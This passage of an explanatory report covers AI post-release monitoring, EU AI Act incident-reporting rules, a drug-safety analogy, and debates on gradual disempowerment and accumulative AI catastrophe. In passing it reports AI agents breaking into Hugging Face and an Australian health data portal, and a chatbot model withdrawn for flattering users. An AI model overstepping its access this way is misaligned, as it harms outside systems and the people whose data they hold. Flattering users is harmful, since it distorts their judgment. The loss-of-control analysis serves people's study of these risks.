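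Some of the excitement about Moltbook was exaggerated. The site claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. A study of those first days collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments. Even if a different agent had written each one, those agents would make up only about 1.5 percent of the claimed number. The study may have missed some posts, but registration was a poor measure of activity. The agents' visits were also weak evidence that they wanted company, since their owners had set them up with instructions to check the site, even if the owners did not write each post.

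### Why records matter

Srinivasan and colleagues could work out why their teams failed because they had a transcript of everything each agent did. Nobody had a record that complete for Moltbook. The site stored the posts, but the files that shaped an agent's behaviour were on its owner's computer, and the agent's memory files usually left out much of what it had read. If an agent followed a harmful instruction from a post, an investigator might need records from the site, the owner and the company that ran the model.

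Even a company with its own records can take a long time to work out what its AI agents have done. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In mid-September it was still searching its logs and finding incidents it had not known about, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. It had found roughly two dozen by then and expected the review to take months.

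Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI's agents broke into a government health data portal in June, that OpenAI discovered this in August, and that it told the government on 10 September by writing to a general email inbox. The delay left the people responsible for the portal without a warning from OpenAI for about three months.

A company that keeps logs therefore also needs to be able to search them to find every outside system its agents have touched, and to connect each action to the agent that took it, the instructions it was following and a person who can answer for it. This is much easier to set up before the agents start work than after something has gone wrong.

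## The legal duty to watch a system after release

Until recently, AI companies mostly decided for themselves which records to keep and which harms to look for. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that is taking effect in stages, makes some of this work compulsory. Most of its duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a system and puts its name on it. The "deployer", an organization that uses the system in its work, such as a school or a bank, has lighter duties. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for a list of sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, credit and education.

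### Purpose, misuse and modification

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documentation. If a company's manual says a system is for homework only but its website advertises the system as a friend, the company therefore can't rely on the manual alone to establish the intended purpose.

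"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense does not require bad faith. The landlord who bought a lender's scores to choose tenants would be misusing them if the lender could have predicted that use. Providers of high-risk systems have to assess the risks of such misuse before release, and later add any risks that monitoring reveals.

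A "substantial modification" is a change to the system after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. It usually requires a new assessment. The definition covers only changes to the system, so a change in who uses it does not count. A rule like this would not have required anyone to review the residency match algorithm when couples began to apply.

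EU legislators can also respond to a new use by changing the law. In 2026 they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, citing the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act passed. The ban took effect on 2 December. It covers apps built for this purpose. It also covers other systems for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

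### Monitoring plans and incident reports

*Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan* (Springlex, 2024) requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it throughout its lifetime. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider sets out its methods in a monitoring plan, and the effort should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

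Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national regulator. An incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (Future of Life Institute, *Article 73*). The provider must report once it finds a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The deadline is normally 15 days after learning of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, which companies have criticized. The European Commission tried to clarify them in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI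 incidents* (2025).

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

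A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes how a company can meet these duties. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release, for example by collecting users' feedback and giving outside evaluators access. They also agree to report incidents, explicitly including serious harm to mental health, within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Each signatory must divide responsibility for risk into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

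OpenAI told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### What applies in December 2026

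In July 2026, shortly before most of the Act was due to apply, the EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

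| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including incident reports | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as education and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 apply yet. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment did not change the Act's general start date, and the amendment did not postpone these two articles. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore treats them as already in force for AI in certain regulated products. But the amendment did postpone the article that defines which systems are high-risk, so a provider could argue that it legally has no high-risk systems to monitor yet. The Commission's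 guidance on monitoring plans is not due until September 2027.

The amended text, in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts systems already on the market from the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption spares companies from redoing old paperwork, but many emergent harms arise when the surroundings of an unchanged system change.

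### A tutor that becomes a confidant

Suppose a company sells schools a mathematics tutor built on another company's general-purpose model. The tutor sets exercises, marks the answers and uses the marks to choose the next exercise. Within a few months, many pupils are also talking to it late at night about loneliness and trouble at home.

The tutor will be high-risk because it marks homework, and the Act's list includes AI that evaluates learning and uses the results to steer it. Its provider would therefore have to monitor it. Emotional support is not on the list, so a chatbot sold purely as a companion would usually avoid these duties, even if far more children confided in it.

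The provider could hardly call the new use unforeseeable, because Adam Raine and Mathias Habib both used ChatGPT for schoolwork before their conversations turned to suicide. The pupils' behaviour isn't a substantial modification, because the tutor has not changed. A "wellbeing mode" added by the provider would alter the intended purpose and require a new assessment. A school that made such a change itself could take on the provider's duties.

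The provider has the main duty to notice harms after release. A monitoring plan that tracked only whether the tutor marks answers correctly would be hard to defend, since the provider must also keep its assessment of foreseeable misuse up to date. The school must monitor the tutor according to the provider's instructions, but instructions about mathematics would give a teacher little reason to check what pupils write at midnight. The company behind the general-purpose model has its own duties if the model poses systemic risk, though it may not know that its customer's users are children.

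The provider must report a serious incident to the regulator in the country where it happened. A school that identifies one must immediately tell the provider and then the regulator. If one company had made both the tutor and the model, the report would normally go to the AI Office. The 2026 amendment also gave the office power to inspect such companies and order them to keep data.

**Whether slow harm counts.** If a pupil dies by suicide and the conversations suggest that the tutor contributed, the provider must report it within ten days. Severe depression that develops over a school year could also qualify, because the definition includes indirect harm to health. But the word "incident" suggests an event on a particular date, and each conversation may look harmless. A class that becomes lonelier without anyone falling ill would almost certainly not count.

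It may also be impossible to prove a link between the tutor and any one pupil's illness, even if the tutor harms many pupils. Suppose 50,000 pupils use it, and it raises the share who develop depression in a year from 8 to 9 percent. The tutor would then cause 500 of the 4,500 cases. If nothing distinguishes those 500, the chance that it caused any particular case is one in nine. A provider that judged each case separately might report none of them.

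Comparing the 50,000 pupils with an otherwise similar group of the same size would easily reveal the difference, since chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.4 points. A school with 500 pupils would have only five extra cases on average, too few to distinguish from chance. Someone therefore has to combine data from many schools, but a company's duty to report an incident begins only once it has reason to suspect one.

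As of December 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply to this tutor. If it went on sale now and its design never changed significantly, they might not apply until 2030 in state schools and might never apply in private ones. The duties of the company that provides the general-purpose model already apply.

### Why organizations find monitoring difficult

For NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues asked practitioners what prevents better monitoring. They held three workshops in 2025, attended by about 200 outside experts and by staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers.

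Participants found drift hard to detect because the correct answers needed to check a system's output often arrive late, cost too much or never become available. Organizations also lack agreed baselines and thresholds for action. The tutor's provider could check a sample of its marking, but it would have no baseline for how often pupils should confide in a mathematics program.

Information about how a system is used is also scattered. A model's developer may not know how people use it unless its customers monitor that use and report what they find. Activity logs can contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Several participants did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

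Even companies that could share information may have reasons not to. Disclosure can expose them to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets, and customers may not want to pay extra for monitoring. Regulation can also hinder monitoring. One participant complained that an organization could take months to approve a field study because compliance had become so burdensome.

The report questions whether incident records can work at all for large-scale impacts. It quotes a paper on harm that is "potentially unobservable at the individual level" because it is spread across thousands of people, as in the tutor example. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, and their developers can't recall them.

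The report records opinions, mostly from people who work on monitoring, so it can't show how common each problem is. Its quotations come from notes, not recordings. Still, participants devoted a larger share of their comments to how people and AI systems interact than the published papers did, which suggests a gap in research.

### What companies promise to look for

Many leading developers publish safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The last column below shows what a company could score by matching the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion.

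| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This measure covers open-ended searches at any stage, so it only indirectly shows what companies look for after release. The frameworks focus on dangers named in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a company following one would have little reason to study whether pupils were becoming dependent on an AI tutor.

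The scores measure written promises, and a company may do more than it promises. In 2024, for example, Anthropic was using Clio to search for unexpected uses of Claude. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgment, and they used a standard that their own organization, SaferAI, helped develop. The results also date from 2025, and companies revise their frameworks. Still, a low score matters if a law holds companies to their written commitments.

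California's 2025 act on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of them. This gives companies a reason to promise little, or to use phrases such as "may consider", which Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, but it defines these mainly in terms of catastrophic harm and loss of control, so it would not cover an AI tutor that made pupils lonelier.

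Another California law from 2025, SB 243, regulates companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The tutor might qualify as a companion if it can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, even if the company doesn't sell it as one. But a count of referrals would miss a pupil who became dependent on the tutor without mentioning suicide.

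### The comparison with drug safety

Williams and Scurrell proposed monitoring AI much as regulators monitor medicines. Regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval because trials are too small to find rare reactions. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in a trial, there is about a 74 percent chance that none of them will have the reaction. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 will have it.

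Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected reactions to national databases, using a standard medical vocabulary. No single report has to prove that the drug was responsible. Instead, analysts look for symptoms that appear unusually often with one drug:

reporting ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the symptom ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose 10 percent of the reports about a drug (20 of 200) mention liver injury, compared with 2 percent of reports about all other drugs. The ratio is 5, which would normally lead to an investigation. Regulators can then compare the medical records of people who took the drug with those of similar people who did not.

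No monitoring system for AI is as complete. Some public databases collect AI incidents, but they use different criteria and depend heavily on news coverage. AI also has no equivalent of doctors, who see the patient, know which drug they took and work independently of its maker. A doctor who treats a depressed teenager may never ask about chatbots. Health records rarely show who uses which AI system, so researchers can't easily make the comparison that would reveal the tutor's 500 extra cases.

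Copying the drug system would not solve all of this, because a chatbot, unlike a pill, can change overnight under the same name. Reports about "the tutor" might combine several versions, only one of them harmful. The reporting ratio also depends on differences between products. If every chatbot encouraged dependence equally and the database contained only chatbots, each would have a ratio of about 1 and none would stand out.

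Drugs also mainly affect the people who take them, whereas what people read on Facebook could harm Rohingya who did not use it. And drug regulators look for damage to health, which most people agree is bad. A system like theirs could have found patients whose kidney treatment came too late, but regulators could not have used it to decide whether race belonged in the equation.

Even for drugs, voluntary reporting misses most reactions, but it lets a regulator notice a pattern without waiting for the manufacturer to suspect its own product.

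### How far the duty should extend

One argument for wider duties is that when a company delays disclosing an incident, as OpenAI did with the break-in at Australia's health portal, people outside the company who are at risk go without a warning. A shared reporting system would also alert other companies when one has an accident.

Critics reply that the existing rules are already too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the 2026 amendment mostly delayed them without fixing them. A small company may have to hire specialists to write monitoring plans that a large one can produce easily. A tool like Anthropic's Clio would make it cheap to find new uses, but reviewing the troubling conversations and helping the pupils would cost far more.

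Privacy is a harder problem. Such a tool could reveal the new use without identifying anyone, but the company would have to identify a child in danger to help. A law that required companies to identify these children would create a large store of children's private information.

A wider duty also needs a workable definition of what to report. Regulators could not read a report on every conversation about loneliness, but they would miss slow harm if providers reported only proven injuries. One solution is to require providers to report changes in use. The tutor's provider might have to notify the regulator when more than 5 percent of conversations concern something other than schoolwork, and explain how it has reassessed the risks. It would not have to prove that anyone had been hurt, and it could send totals without naming pupils.

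Any such threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, and a company could avoid it by describing its product more broadly. Pupils can use a "mathematics tutor" for things outside its purpose, but almost any use fits the purpose of a "general assistant for young people". The duty would therefore also have to cover changes in use within a broad purpose, such as a sharp rise in conversations about mental health.

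## Whether harms of this kind can add up to a catastrophe

A duty to report changes in use would deal with one product at a time, but some researchers worry about many such harms building up across a society. The worst outcome they consider is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity could never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that a disaster can be enormous without being existential, as long as people survive and can still rebuild and govern themselves. By that standard, even the genocide in Myanmar was not existential. Anyone who argues that emergent harms could lead to an existential catastrophe has to explain why people would fail to recover.

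### Danger without an accident or a culprit

Analysts used to divide the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that this division draws attention to the last step before a harm and away from the situation that led to it. They argued that a technology changes people's incentives, which can push even competent, well-meaning people into dangerous choices. In many such situations, the risk would stay about the same if only one person behaved differently, so reducing it requires many parties to change together, for example through regulation or a treaty.

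One of their examples is the theory that railways helped cause the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, so the trains could make war more likely while working as intended. Historians still debate this theory. A more recent example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors.

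The argument depends most on the claim that one party's caution makes little difference. If that were false, making each company more careful would be enough. The claim is more plausible in markets where users can switch to a rival. If OpenAI makes ChatGPT less flattering, users who want flattery can move to another chatbot. But Facebook had no close rival in Myanmar, so a more cautious feed there could have reduced the harm by itself.

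### Small disruptions and a weaker society

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how structural risks might end civilization, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim that they would. In Kasirzadeh's "decisive" hypothesis, the familiar one, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that spread between connected parts of society, such as the economy, politics and the military, and worsen one another. Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

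Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and regional conflicts grow into wars that no government can stop.

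The argument depends on society losing its ability to correct itself, because otherwise it could repair one disruption before the next arrived. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which spread from one region to disrupt economies everywhere. But interconnection explains how a crisis could become global better than it explains why the damage would be permanent, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic.

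### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a reason why people might not recover. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
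3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could permanently lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

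No AI system has to malfunction or seek power for this to happen. Each could pass its tests and do what its owner asked.

The most important premise is that institutions serve people largely because the institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that workers have received about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. Governments that tax those workers have a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. Rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Human soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd.

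On the other hand, democracies spend heavily on retired people, whose work they no longer need. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners vote, and that today's workers expect to retire too. As they acknowledge, there has never been a society where almost nobody worked, so it is hard to test whether votes alone would protect people in one.

### Why society might correct itself

In other cases, people noticed a harm and institutions changed. The kidney societies dropped the race adjustment, and OpenAI withdrew its most flattering model within days. The view of AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives reasons to expect this more often than the pessimists do, though the paper does not promise that it will always happen. Kapoor and his colleagues accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly,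 but they argue that its effects will be limited by how fast people and organizations change. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also want many kinds of defence against AI's risks, centred on resilience, the most neglected kind.

Resilience here means society's ability to withstand harms, recover from them and adapt. It is an especially attractive aim for emergent harms, because a hospital that can work safely without its sepsis alarm does not need to predict how the alarm will fail.

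The claim about pace matters most, because slow change gives courts, regulators and professions time to respond. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years. Personal use faces no similar delay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, states that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer. A teenager can start confiding in a chatbot immediately, while a hospital may need a committee's approval, a contract and a year of training before it uses one. The argument from slow change is therefore more reassuring about the gradual replacement of people in institutions than about harm to individual users.

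Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. The people whose jobs AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than the textile workers were. Europe, China and the United States also have very different institutions, which makes a single worldwide outcome less likely. But Jedlička does not expect a peaceful correction, and predicts that the approach of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, perhaps between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced.

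### Whether correction would keep working

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated the objection that people would notice and resist. They answered that the obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for money, and the government would no longer need their taxes. Protest might not help either, if the police could use AI to predict and prevent it.

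*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that visible crises can distract governments from slow ones. In its scenario, set around 2049, officials repeatedly rescue industries on the verge of collapse but do nothing about people's declining role in the economy. The scenario is not evidence that this will happen, but OpenAI's April 2025 rollback was similar on a small scale, because it removed the conspicuous flattery and left the milder kind.

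Jedlička also claims that the two scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. This is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of the accumulative path allows for temporary recoveries. In her account, citizens resist surveillance, but governments respond with more of it. Opposition can therefore speed up a decline as well as stop one, and a critic has to show which is more likely.

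The two camps make different forecasts but agree on much of the remedy. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies to monitor different sectors and share data on emerging risks, much as financial regulators do. Kapoor and colleagues could support that as a way to build resilience. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control would have to happen after AI enters society, by managing how people use it and making sure they can still meet their needs. The camps disagree mainly about whether institutions could still do this work while AI was changing them.

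### A rough count of the harm

The total harm from a flawed chatbot is roughly:

total cases = weekly rate per user × number of users × weeks until detection and repair

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million weekly users and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them each week. That is 8,000 cases a week. If the company took 20 weeks to fix the problem, there would be 160,000 cases, compared with about 4,600 if it took four days.

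Although 160,000 is a large number, it is only one user in 5,000, and new cases stop once the company repairs the product. A series of such failures would be a serious public health problem, but it would not bring down a civilization unless something happened that the formula leaves out.

People may come to depend on the product, making it harder to withdraw. Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement by about six months. In the earlier example, a further delay of 26 weeks would add 208,000 cases if use stayed the same. Dependence can be more serious in essential services. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States faster than the country can protect itself against the risks. An electricity company might be unable to switch off a faulty model until it had another way to run the grid.

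A harm can also weaken people's ability to correct the next one. Employees may forget how to do a job without AI, the public may stop believing accurate warnings, or value lock-in may make people less willing to see a practice as harmful. But failures can teach a company what to test for. The table shows how the example changes over ten successive failures if each one lengthens or shortens the delay before the next repair by 10 percent.

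| Effect of each failure on the next delay | Delay at the tenth failure | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent longer | 47 weeks | 2.5 million |
| No change | 20 weeks | 1.6 million |
| 10 percent shorter | 8 weeks | 1.0 million |

By the thirtieth failure, the delay would be about six years in the top row and one week in the bottom row. The figures are invented, but they show why both camps can look at the same early failures and expect opposite futures. The outcome depends mainly on whether each failure makes society slower or faster at dealing with the next, which is hard to tell from the first few.

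The formula also treats harms as separate events, which they may not be if many institutions rely on the same model. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that humanity has been resilient partly because its many parts did not all fail in the same way. Suppose 100 hospitals use 100 different models, each with a 1 percent chance of failing in a given week. On average, one hospital has a failure each week, and the chance of ten or more failing together is less than one in ten million. If all 100 use the same model, the average is still one failure a week, but all the hospitals fail together in about one week out of 100 and none fail in the rest. The formula gives the same total for both arrangements, but with different models, a hospital in trouble can send its patients to another. A shared model also has advantages, since one repair fixes it everywhere and its developer may be able to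 afford more testing.

### Attempts at measurement

Researchers have only begun to measure whether people are gradually losing control. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, present their study of Claude conversations partly as a step toward measuring this. They suggest that people working with AI assistants will outcompete people working alone before AI competes with people directly. If the assistants distort their users' judgment, important work could reflect human values less, even with a person still nominally in charge. The study cannot show whether this is happening, because it rated single conversations. It would also miss cases where people lose their jobs and any influence over their government even though no conversation distorted their judgment.

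*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) proposes a mathematical index for one person who takes advice from an AI:

*Dis*<sub>t</sub> = *V*<sub>alone</sub> − E[*V*<sub>t</sub>]

*V*<sub>alone</sub> is how well the person could have done without the adviser, and E[*V*<sub>t</sub>] is how well they can expect to do at time *t* after taking its advice. The index measures both against the goals the person had at the start. If someone could have scored 70 alone and now expects 55, the index is 15, which is a loss. If they expect 80, the index is −10 and the adviser has helped. In the model, as the adviser's influence grows, the person can secure less by ignoring it. Someone might therefore do well for years and notice the loss only when the advice turned bad. The model assumes the adviser doesn't change what the person wants.

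To track AI's influence across a society, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the complexity of new laws, which may indicate whether people can still understand them. A rise in any of these would be ambiguous. For example, a company might let AI choose its suppliers because the results please its customers, and its managers might still be able to take the decision back. A useful measure would also have to test whether people could take back the decisions they had given to AI.

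Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. They decline to quantify the gap or the probability of catastrophe, because there is no agreed unit for measuring either capability or control. They note that a widening gap would not by itself prove that existing safeguards were inadequate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similarly cautious. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that losses of individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and affect society more broadly. They call such possibilities "highly speculative" and say that researchers lack methods to detect or measure the combined effects. Kasirzadeh, Kapoor, Bommasani and two of the researchers who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* also helped write the report, though it does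 not necessarily represent every contributor's views.

The report also explains why the evidence may stay limited. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace, and they hold much of the information that outsiders would need to study them. Governments therefore face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Some precautions are worth taking whichever camp is right. A hospital that trains its staff to work without its AI system, and keeps a second system from another developer, will benefit from both precautions the next time its main system fails.
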